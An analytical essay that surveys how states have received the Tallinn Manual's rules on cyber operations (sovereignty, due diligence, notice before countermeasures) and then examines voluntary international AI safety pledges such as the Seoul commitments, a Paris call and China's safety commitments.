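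In cyberspace, though, the boundary between the two kinds of response depends on the disputed Rule 4. Mačák's *On the Shelf, But Close at Hand* begins with a *New York Times* report that US Cyber Command had targeted individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the 2018 midterm elections. Suppose such an operation involves a small intrusion into a computer in Russia that breaks nothing. The intrusion may be mere retorsion if sovereignty is only a background principle, but if sovereignty is a rule that forbids it, the United States needs a prior Russian breach to justify it. A government that expects to run many such operations therefore has a reason to leave the question unanswered.

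### Reasons for silence

Under a policy of silence and ambiguity, a state avoids saying which rules it thinks apply to an incident. States can have several motives for this, and not every motive explains every case.

One reason for governments' silence is to protect intelligence sources. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack, outside security specialists doubted the evidence. FBI director James Comey then revealed that the hackers had sometimes failed to disguise their internet addresses. Later that month, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Naming a culprit leads to demands for proof, and the proof may show the culprit which of its systems to repair. This is a good explanation for the five cases in the study with no official attribution, but not for what governments left out once they had named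 someone. The FBI, for example, could have added that the attack violated US sovereignty without exposing any more sources.

States said nothing about the use of force because they feared escalation. If a president says that the country has suffered an armed attack, voters and allies will ask how the armed forces will respond. If the country belongs to NATO, the alliance also faces the question of whether to treat the attack as one on all its members. In 2022, after a cyber attack that it blamed on Iran disabled government services, Albania considered asking NATO for collective defence but decided against it. Instead, it broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iran's embassy staff 24 hours to leave. This is one of the most severe forms of retorsion, but a state can do it without claiming that anyone used force.

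A state's response to an incident can depend more on diplomacy than on the incident itself. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken security-clearance records and other personal data on more than 21 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect, but the administration made no formal accusation. That September Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of commercial secrets. A public accusation over the personnel records would have made that agreement harder to reach. It would also have had a weak legal basis, since under the Manual peacetime espionage is not unlawful in itself.

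Governments also avoid rules that they may later want to break. When senators asked about the personnel records, Clapper reminded them of the proverb about people who live in glass houses. If a state declares a foreign intrusion unlawful, every other state can quote that declaration against the first state's intelligence agencies. This motive best explains why governments that were willing to name and punish a culprit still would not say which rule it had broken.

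Mačák attributes the shortage of cyber rules to a strategic dilemma innate to the domain. Such a dilemma could arise because the states with the most capable hackers often have the most computers to defend, so a clear rule would both protect and restrict them. They know fairly well which of their own operations a rule would prohibit, but its protection depends on whether their opponents obey it. Ambiguity can therefore look safer to each of them, even if all would be better off with a rule that everyone kept.

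### What silence is evidence of

Efrony and Shany's first main finding is that it is "unclear whether states are ready to accept the Tallinn Rules". Their second is that states show uneven interest in promoting legal certainty. Neither finding shows that states rejected the rules, though the paper's title, which suggests an unused book, could give that impression.

A rough calculation shows why that conclusion would be hasty. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to accept or reject Rule 4. Suppose also that a government that accepts the rule says nothing about it in eight incidents out of ten, for the reasons above, and that one that rejects it says nothing in nine out of ten. A single silence then raises the probability of rejection from 50% to only about 53%. Eleven silences would raise it to about 79% if each came from a separate decision, but they did not. The United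 States was the main victim of the Sony and DNC hacks and one of the victims of NotPetya, and a single policy of keeping its options open could explain its conduct in all three. The eleven incidents therefore provide much less evidence about what states believe than eleven separate decisions would.

Victim governments that say nothing about foreign hacking might slowly be conceding that it is legal. The International Law Commission concluded that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful, provided that the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. The argument is strongest for incidents that passed without any public response. It is weak in the Sony, DNC and NotPetya cases, where governments condemned the operation and imposed sanctions. No one could reasonably take those responses for consent, although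 they do not show whether the governments objected on legal grounds.

The replies to the article, published together in a symposium, mostly dispute what the evidence means rather than the evidence itself. Boer objects to the assumption that the Manual's rules are the law against which to measure states. Another contribution draws on the international lawyer Oscar Schachter, who pictured a legal order as a building with three floors. Conduct is on the ground floor, law is on the second, and public values and policy aims are on the third, with stairs and escalators running both ways. Obama's "norms of behavior" and the FBI's "acceptable state behavior" belong on the top floor. On this view, such language may be a stage in the making of law, since governments often condemn a practice as wrong before they agree that it is illegal. But it can also move an issue away from law. If states keep condemning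 an act only in moral terms, others may conclude that they do not think it unlawful.

Another contribution takes states' reluctance as a sign that the Manual's rules were the wrong ones for them. The experts reasoned by analogy from land, sea and air, where a state controls a definite space, and cyberspace may be too different for those analogies to work. This objection is serious for Rule 4, since data can cross several countries in a second without anyone choosing the route. It is less persuasive for the rule against intervention, which protects a state's political choices wherever the interference takes place. If bad analogies were the main problem, officials should have been more willing to discuss the DNC hack in terms of intervention than the Sony hack in terms of sovereignty. They were only slightly more willing, and only in a speech that did not apply the rule to Russia. States' motives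 for staying silent seem to explain their reluctance better than the analogies do.

Mačák is more optimistic about the Manual. He describes cyberspace as underregulated but not ungoverned, and argues that initiatives from outside government, including the Manual, have a critical role in developing the law that applies there. The title of his essay suggests that a book on the shelf may still be close at hand. This is plausible, because legal advisers can consult the Manual privately, and a study of public statements would miss that. But it is also a convenient defence, because critics cannot check whether private use happens.

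### The forecast about joint responses

Efrony and Shany concluded that the growing need for coordinated responses to cyber attacks might lead states to look more favourably on the Tallinn Rules. The reasoning is sound, because governments that want to accuse another state jointly can't each keep their reasons to themselves. They have to agree on the accusation, and their lawyers will find it easier to start from an existing text than to draft one together. The joint accusation against Russia over NotPetya, a few months before the article came out, was an early example of such coordination.

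Coordination did become more common, but it has often led to weaker legal language. In July 2021 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and NATO issued statements on the same day about the mass hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers. The US and British governments blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. The EU, which needed the agreement of 27 governments, said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory and contradicted the voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour that all UN members had endorsed. Every member of a coalition has already accepted those norms, and invoking them creates no legal commitment. A charge under Rule 4 would have required all 27 governments to agree that sovereignty is a rule and that someone had broken it. The forecast underrated competition from the UN norms, which were even less demanding than the Manual.

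## Which Tallinn rules states have accepted and rejected since 2018

In a May 2018 speech, the UK attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual, saying that international law contains no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. Most governments still avoided the subject at the time. Many more have since published national positions explaining how they think international law applies to cyber operations.

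*International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a book from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, counts 23 states that had published a position by December 2021, 12 of them that year. Another 12 did so during the UN cyber talks that ended in July 2025, and Belgium and Slovenia followed, bringing the total to 37. Many of the 2021 positions responded to a UN expert group's invitation to its members' governments to contribute. The UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) contains 15 of those governments' texts. The Manual had raised many of the questions, and the UN gave governments an occasion to answer them.

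Two regional organisations have also taken joint positions. The African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted one unanimously on 29 January 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, and the Union's Assembly later endorsed it. The Council of the European Union followed with its *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* on 18 November 2024. In April 2024, only 13 of the 27 EU members had their own positions, according to EU Cyber Direct's *European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*.

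National and joint positions together cover 103 states: 55 in the African Union, 27 in the EU and 21 others. A joint position is weaker evidence of any one member's view than a national one, because a small ministry may accept wording it has not examined closely, and negotiators tend to leave out points on which members disagree.

### Whether violating sovereignty is unlawful

According to the Manual's experts, a state can break Rule 4 either by causing harm on another state's territory or by interfering with work that only a government does, such as running elections or collecting taxes. They agreed that physical damage counts as harm and that disabling equipment sometimes does, but they could not agree about anything milder.

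Wright accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to international law, but he was not persuaded that it creates a specific ban on cyber operations beyond the existing ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. The United States has come close to this view but has not adopted it. In 2020 the Defense Department's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, said that state practice was not widespread and consistent enough to show a general prohibition. Most other NATO members that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can violate, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a report on a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for CCDCOE.

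Brazil gave the most direct answer to the British argument in 2021. In a passage collected in *Sovereignty*, part of the Cyber Law Toolkit's online database of state views, Brazil argued that neither practice nor *opinio juris* supports a new customary rule *allowing* states to violate sovereignty by computer. The two governments disagree about which side bears the burden of proof. The UK looks for practice that would establish a prohibition in cyberspace, while Brazil assumes that the general prohibition already applies and looks for practice that would establish an exception. Both find too little. Because states hide most of their cyber operations, whichever side bears the burden will usually fail to meet it.

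Brazil's starting point is better, since UN members have repeatedly agreed that existing international law applies to their use of computers. But it helps only if that law already prohibited intrusions that do no harm, and the sceptics doubt that it did.

States that accept the rule disagree about how much harm it takes to break it. Germany excludes negligible effects. Canada requires significant harm, and thinks that only forcing the victim to reboot or reinstall an operating system probably does not qualify. France treats any unauthorised penetration of its systems as a breach, and China lists unauthorised penetration as a possible violation. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls the view that requires no harm "pure" sovereignty and the view that requires harm "relative" sovereignty. It lists only France, Iran and Switzerland as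 supporting the pure view before the African Union adopted it.

That count omits China and depends on how one reads the positions. The Toolkit lists Switzerland among the states that partly follow the Manual. The African Union's position transformed the debate because the Union represents so many states, but customary law also requires states to act in line with their stated views. Few of the governments that hold the strict view have shown that their own intelligence services respect it.

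At the UN, states as different as Austria, Japan, South Africa and Viet Nam argued that sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, while Israel warned against using the talks to settle the question. All members could agree only that sovereignty, and the "norms and principles that flow from" it, apply to states' use of computers. That wording leaves the question open, so both the UK and Brazil can accept it.

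The disagreement over sovereignty matters most when an operation causes harm without trying to force a decision on anyone. If a state tested new malware on a foreign port and stopped its cranes for two days, most states would call that a violation of sovereignty. Britain would consider it unlawful only if it amounted to a use of force, coerced the government or broke some other specific rule.

### A copied file under seven legal views

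Espionage shows how far apart the positions are. Suppose Brenn's intelligence service, working from its own headquarters, logs in to a server at Avia's trade ministry and copies 40,000 files about a coming negotiation. The intrusion damages nothing and doesn't disrupt the ministry's work.

| View applied | Has Brenn broken international law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual | Not by the spying alone | The method may be unlawful, but the experts disagreed about remote spying with severe effects |
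| African Union | Yes | Entering the server without permission is enough |
| France | Yes | Any unauthorised penetration is a breach |
| Brazil | Probably | It treats intercepting telecommunications as a violation |
| Germany | Probably not | There was no physical harm or loss of function |
| Canada | No | Cyber espionage does not breach sovereignty |
| United Kingdom | No | There is no separate rule, and the copying coerced nobody |

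If Avia takes the French view, it can demand that Brenn delete the files and consider countermeasures if Brenn refuses. If it takes the Canadian view, it can expel diplomats or prosecute the hackers under its own criminal law, but it has no legal claim against Brenn.

Small changes to the facts can matter as much. If one of Brenn's officers had entered the ministry and copied the files onto a USB stick, the Czech Republic would call it a violation, because its position covers operations by foreign agents who are physically present. Most of the Manual's experts would agree. If Brenn had encrypted the files and delayed pension payments, the Czech Republic would also call that a violation, because it disrupted a government function, and Germany and Canada would have much more reason to do the same.

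The strict view would also make Avia's own remote spying unlawful. No court is likely to enforce that, since states seldom sue each other over spying.

### Whether states must stop attacks from their territory

Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that infringe other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them, and Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts drew on the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

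The UK won that case, but it does not accept that the duty binds states in cyberspace. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence* lists the UK, Canada, Israel and New Zealand as states that treat the duty as a voluntary norm, and the United States holds much the same view. The Toolkit also lists twelve states that regard the duty as binding, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and Sweden. Costa Rica, Denmark and the African Union also regard it as binding.

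Canada's position is borderline. It uses the Court's words but replaces "must" with "should", and describes what a state is "expected" to do. The ComplexDiscovery report names only the UK and the United States as NATO members that deny the duty. Canada's lawyers may well have chosen words that both sides could cite as support.

Israel's then deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, argued against a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace in a 2020 speech available on UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal. He said that due diligence seemed useful in fields such as environmental law, but that the UN expert group of 2015 had presented it for cyberspace as a voluntary norm. His argument has a weakness, because a state can endorse a voluntary norm even when a binding duty already covers the same conduct. Estonia supports the duty on the practical grounds that victims often cannot prove a government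 was behind an attack, and without the duty they would have no claim against the state whose territory it came from.

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 14* shows why it matters whether due diligence is binding. A criminal group in one country attacks town halls and hospitals in another with ransomware. Suppose the host government knows about the attacks and could stop them, but does nothing. If due diligence is binding, the host has broken international law, and the victim state may be able to take countermeasures against it. France and Denmark both say so expressly. If due diligence is only a norm, the victim can complain, impose lawful sanctions or ask for help.

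Many poorer states cannot monitor their own networks, so the African Union limited the binding duty. A state must take measures within its capacity, and is not presumed to know about an attack merely because it controls the territory. Costa Rica goes further than the Manual by requiring basic precautions in advance, such as a cybercrime law and an emergency response team.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what a responsible government should do than about the consequences if it does not. At the UN, they could not even agree on whether the duty of due diligence is binding, and the 2025 final report mentions it only as one of the topics states discussed.

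### Whether a victim must give warning

The Manual covers notice before countermeasures in its commentary on Rule 21, not in a separate rule. The commentary largely follows Article 52 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Article 52 requires an injured state to call on the other state to comply, give notice of its decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. A state that has to act urgently to preserve its rights may skip the notice and the offer, but the exception does not mention the call to comply.

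In his 2018 speech Wright also disagreed with the Commission about prior notice. He said that the UK was not always legally obliged to warn a hostile state before responding to a covert intrusion, because the law could not require it to expose "highly sensitive capabilities". In 2021 the UK added that, for the same reason, it might also not have to call on the hostile state to comply with the law first. Israel took a similar view of notice in 2020, arguing that an opponent who expects a cyber operation can block it.

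This part of the British position has much more support than its denial of Rule 4. None of the positions in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Countermeasures*, which run to April 2024, requires notice in every case. Austria, the Czech Republic, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland allow a state to skip notice in urgent cases. In 2021 the United States went slightly further than Article 52 by applying the urgency exception to the call to comply as well. Norway also accepts secrecy as a reason to skip notice, and Costa Rica would drop the procedure whenever it would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure.

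An exception for secrecy would excuse more countermeasures from the notice requirement than an exception for urgency. Suppose Avia finds the server from which Brenn is attacking its hospitals. A warning would let Brenn move the attack to another server within minutes, so either exception would allow Avia to act without warning. But if Avia spends three months planning to disable the unit responsible, through a flaw it has secretly found in the unit's software, the action is no longer urgent and only the secrecy exception can excuse the lack of warning. Many cyber countermeasures depend on secret access of this kind, so an exception for secrecy would remove most of the notice requirement.

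Brazil doubts that all of the International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures were customary law, and fears that powerful states will abuse them or retaliate against the wrong country. Canada accepts countermeasures but wants state practice to define the notice requirement more precisely. That may take a long time if governments respond in secret.

### How much the positions owe to the Manual

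Germany is the clearest example of a state openly relying on the Manual. In 2021 it said it "essentially concurs" with the Manual's position that physical harm violates sovereignty, and it cited the Manual again on loss of function. According to the Toolkit, Canada and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed the same approach, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland follow the Manual to some extent.

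The Czech Republic's 2020 passage on sovereignty appears to restate the Tallinn Manual without mentioning it. Its categories are physical harm, disruption of infrastructure, interference with government functions, and operations by agents physically present in the country, all of which appear in the Manual's commentary. Both texts could have drawn on older law, but the passage's use of "inherently governmental functions" for data and online services suggests that the wording came from the Manual or from writers who had read it.

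Canada's remark about reinstalling an operating system is even better evidence that the Manual affected what at least one government decided to say. The Manual's experts had argued about this question when they discussed loss of function, and they left it open. Canada answered it, and few governments would raise so technical a point unprompted.

States also cite the Manual to disagree with it. Most of its experts thought that a state hit by a large-scale cyber attack from a private group could lawfully, as a last resort, use force in the country where the group was based if that country was unwilling or unable to stop it. France named the experts when it rejected this view in 2019. The African Union also takes a stricter view of sovereignty than the experts could agree on.

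Governments have therefore adopted the Manual selectively, often rule by rule. Most states with a view on Rule 4 accept it, but many set a threshold that the experts did not. Most states with published views support Rule 6, although several of the most capable cyber powers reject it. States broadly agree with the Manual that the notice requirement has exceptions. Kasper and Veersalu caution that omitting an issue from a state's position does not signal agreement.

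### Help for governments without a position

Foreign ministries drafting a national position can now start with two guides instead of the 600-page Manual. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024) collects advice from states that have published positions on what a position is for, what it should cover and how to draft it. CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025) is more detailed. It covers the reasons for having a position, the process, the legal substance and the presentation, and includes a two-page checklist. CCDCOE and the University of Exeter produced the 176-page handbook with the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries, and presented it in Tallinn in May 2025 and at the UN in July.

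Before the handbook was written, 77 officials from 46 countries attended closed meetings in Washington, Singapore and Addis Ababa, according to HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook*. The handbook therefore drew on officials from far more countries than had published positions at the time. It also warns that other states may take silence for consent, which may be a small ministry's best reason to publish a position.

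The Cyber Law Toolkit is more useful once an incident has happened. It combines invented scenarios with legal analysis, a list of real incidents and the texts of national positions. After the 2025 update, it had 35 scenarios, nearly 80 incidents and the views of 35 states and both regional organisations, according to the University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* (2025). A lawyer at Avia's foreign ministry could look up a scenario similar to the copying of the files, then check what Brenn has said about sovereignty. If Brenn has endorsed the strict view, Avia can quote that position in its complaint.

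CCDCOE commissioned the Manual, helps to edit the Toolkit and helped to write the handbook. The Toolkit's other partners include the US Naval War College, where Schmitt taught, but also Wuhan University and the Red Cross, so it is not simply a NATO project. Its analysis still tends to start from the Manual's positions. The page on sovereignty describes the dispute over Rule 4 but then treats sovereignty as a rule, and the page on due diligence treats that duty as binding. Both pages note that states disagree. But an adviser with little time will probably rely on the Toolkit's analysis, so the Manual may influence that adviser's government even if nobody there opens it.

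### Whether accusations now name a rule

Governments making prominent public accusations since 2018 have mostly not said which rule the other state broke, which suggests that their positions on the rules have not changed how they behave in a dispute. In October 2018 the UK blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU, for a series of attacks "in flagrant violation of international law", but did not say which law. In February 2020 several governments accused the GRU of an attack that had defaced thousands of Georgian websites and interrupted television broadcasts. The UK described it as an attempt to undermine Georgia's sovereignty. This was political language, because the UK's position was that there was no rule of sovereignty for Russia to break.

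A state can leave a rule out of an accusation and still be consistent with its own position on that rule. In May 2025 the Czech government accused a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security of a long espionage campaign against an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry. The government condemned the campaign and said it contradicted China's public declarations, but did not claim a violation of sovereignty. The Czech list of sovereignty violations does not include copying data remotely without disrupting anything, so the government's lawyers may have concluded that it had no such claim.

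In April 2025 France blamed the GRU for attacks on about ten French organisations since 2021, and for earlier operations against a television network and the 2017 presidential election. Under the legal position France published in 2019, every unauthorised penetration of French systems by a foreign state violates French sovereignty. That position plainly applied to this case, but the foreign ministry did not invoke it and instead accused Russia of acting contrary to the UN's voluntary norms. It may have had one of the usual reasons, such as not wanting other states to apply the same standard to French operations.

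## International pledges that ask developers for safety frameworks

Governments became involved with safety frameworks at a much earlier stage than with the Tallinn Manual, because they asked companies to write them.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In between, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. The British hosts had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments noted the relevance of cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct", but only "where appropriate". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea asked companies for much more definite commitments.

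### The Seoul commitments

On the summit's opening day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, which reprints the official announcement, lists all 16. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

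Any company without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure the risks of its most capable models, at what point it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and how it would keep the risk below that point. If no safeguard could keep it there, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

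Each company chose its own thresholds. Companies were supposed to consult trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody had to approve those thresholds. Northlake, the invented developer that worries about attacks on utilities, could have signed and set its threshold at either a quarter or nine tenths of utility networks.

The International AI Safety Report counted at least 12 companies with a safety framework in November 2025, whether or not they had signed the pledge in Seoul. Even if all 12 were among the 16 original signatories, the other four would have had no framework nine months after the deadline, and they faced no penalty for it.

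The deadline does seem to have prompted other signatories to publish. Meta, Microsoft and G42, one of the two Emirati signatories, all released their first frameworks in the week before the Paris summit opened, with no other obvious reason for the timing. Frameworks from later in 2025 are weaker evidence, because the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply that August and gave companies a separate reason to write one. The earliest frameworks predate the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs months before it, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before. The governments persuaded other developers to adopt a practice that a few already followed.

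### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting continued talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). It ended with a declaration, which the French presidency released as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Governments and companies signed the same text, unlike in Seoul, where companies had made promises at the request of governments.

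It is unclear who signed the Paris call, because government accounts differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The extra states could have signed later, since the call stayed open to new endorsements, but the Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions the prime minister's part in the discussion but no signature.

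*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Only five of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments are on the Canadian list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the newcomers do work that has little to do with the risks that the call is mostly about. Synthesia, for example, makes video avatars.

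The developers' promises are the most specific. They committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including models in training or internal use. They also promised to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, they only acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards. Several signatories publish open weights, and they cannot shut down copies running on other people's computers.

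Governments committed to offer whistleblowers confidential ways to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They made a weaker statement on liability, recognising only a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

Governments, developers and researchers jointly promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, which requires nothing in countries where no such standards exist.

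These commitments have no deadlines. The signatories want to build on an existing international network of government testing bodies, and they agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. They did not assign anyone to check whether they keep their promises. The earlier Seoul pledge asked for less, but it did ask developers for a safety framework by a set date.

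### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026). The foundation published ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch. They had helped develop the principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

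Reports conflict on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. An article with no byline, Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), reports that none of them formally signed, and that royal sources cited the companies' help with the drafting and their presence at the reception as signs of support. The second account is more likely to be right, because the sources would have had little need to mention attendance if the companies had signed. No state signed, though Prime Minister Andy Burnham was among the guests.

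The principles are much more general than anything in the Seoul text. AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms in proportion to their roles. Decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty should remain with humans. The drafters also called for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. These are closer to the subject of a safety framework, but the drafters set no threshold or reporting duty. The text is not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The foundation promised only to keep supporting international efforts on AI.

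Any real follow-up will probably come from the British government. Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* reports that Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Negotiators are not yet required to start from the Dumfries text.

### Selective signature

A government or company signs selectively when it endorses some voluntary texts but not comparable ones, or when it signs a text but avoids the laws that would give it force. Canada, the United States and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but have made different choices since then.

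| State | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Paris call, November 2026 | Voluntary arrangements at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Agreement with AI companies on data centres |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | AI Safety Commitments |

Canada has endorsed an international AI pledge without passing its own proposed AI law. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* reported that the government endorsed the February 2025 statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to do. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had died that January, when Parliament was suspended before passing it. The government has since relied heavily on voluntary arrangements. Global News describes one in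 which AI companies agreed to limit the noise and pollution from new data centres. It also reports that the government is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer that also signed the Paris call. The government is therefore funding one of the companies it would have to hold to the pledge.

Canada would find it difficult to keep some of its Paris promises without legislation. A ministry can set up a confidential telephone line for whistleblowers by itself. But if an engineer calls it and the employer sues for breaching a confidentiality agreement, the ministry can't stop the lawsuit unless a statute protects the engineer. So Canada's treatment of whistleblowers will be a good test of whether its signature affects its laws.

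The United States stays out of international texts but runs its own voluntary scheme. At the February 2025 summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could hold back AI. In September 2026 the White House reached its Joint Commitment with major developers. A government that prefers voluntary promises to regulation might still avoid the Paris call, because it can set the terms of its own scheme and change them without foreign governments' consent. Its absence weakened the call less than it could have, since American companies can choose to join a pledge addressed to developers without their government, as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did in Paris.

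China is harder to classify. It was among the 61 countries that signed the February 2025 statement, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. It did not join the more specific call in November 2026 and, like the United States, has a domestic scheme. Its companies are also the best examples of developers that sign in only one country. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance all signed the Chinese commitments, but none of them was among the 16 companies in Seoul or the ten in Paris. Zhipu was an exception because it signed in Seoul.

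Google signed in Seoul and helped to draft the Dumfries principles but did not sign the Paris call, so it fits none of these patterns.

### China's commitments and frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. Their main promises, as translated in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), were to assess models for safety before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. Testing would include red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen assessment of risks from AI abuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined.

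These promises partly overlap with those made in Seoul, but the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote do not commit a company to state in advance which capability would make it stop. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt such frameworks, which suggests that the commitments alone have not led developers to do so.

In July 2025, two Chinese organizations published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to use. They were the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Under the framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues, and a model that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. One red line is making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework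 names two sets of test questions that developers can use to check for this.

This document has the form of a safety framework, but its origin is closer to that of the Tallinn Manual because specialists wrote it as a model for others. If Northlake adopted it, the company would no longer set its thresholds alone, but it would still decide how to run the tests and whether to act on the result.

The government's own guidance is broader. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework with China's computer emergency response centre in September 2024 and updated it a year later. It covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI, and grades risks by the system's intelligence, the setting in which people use it and the scale of that use. A related TC260 guide on emergencies sorts incidents into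 ten categories and four levels of severity. It asks providers to prepare for incidents, watch for early signs, respond quickly and review their response.

All of these texts exist alongside binding rules. Since August 2023, providers in China of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. But a company that needs a regulator's approval for its next product has a strong reason to sign a state-backed alliance's commitments. This may be why several leading Chinese developers signed at home but not abroad. It also makes the Chinese commitments less voluntary than the Paris call.

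### Whether pledges need teeth

Critics usually object that nobody enforces such pledges. The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris call lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because it hadn't worked before.

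The Seoul commitments had no enforcement, yet several companies published frameworks just before the deadline. This is good evidence that a pledge can lead companies to publish frameworks, but it doesn't show whether they will follow them. Publishing a framework is easy compared with delaying a profitable model to comply with it.

Supporters of pledges can reply that a shared format and a public record are useful even without penalties. Suppose Northlake reports that its model broke into four of 20 replica networks after engineers had removed its training to refuse. A rival reports that its own model broke into only one of 20, and advertises it as four times safer. But the rival left the refusals in place, and its model refused to attack 15 of the networks. It succeeded in one of the five attacks it tried, which is the same 20% success rate as Northlake's. Five attempts are too few to show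 that the models are equally dangerous, but they don't support the claim that the rival's is safer. If both companies had to report refusals in a standard format, a competent reader could see this. Global News makes a similar point about the Paris call's repository, which would let outsiders compare models instead of interpreting developers' often cryptic warnings.

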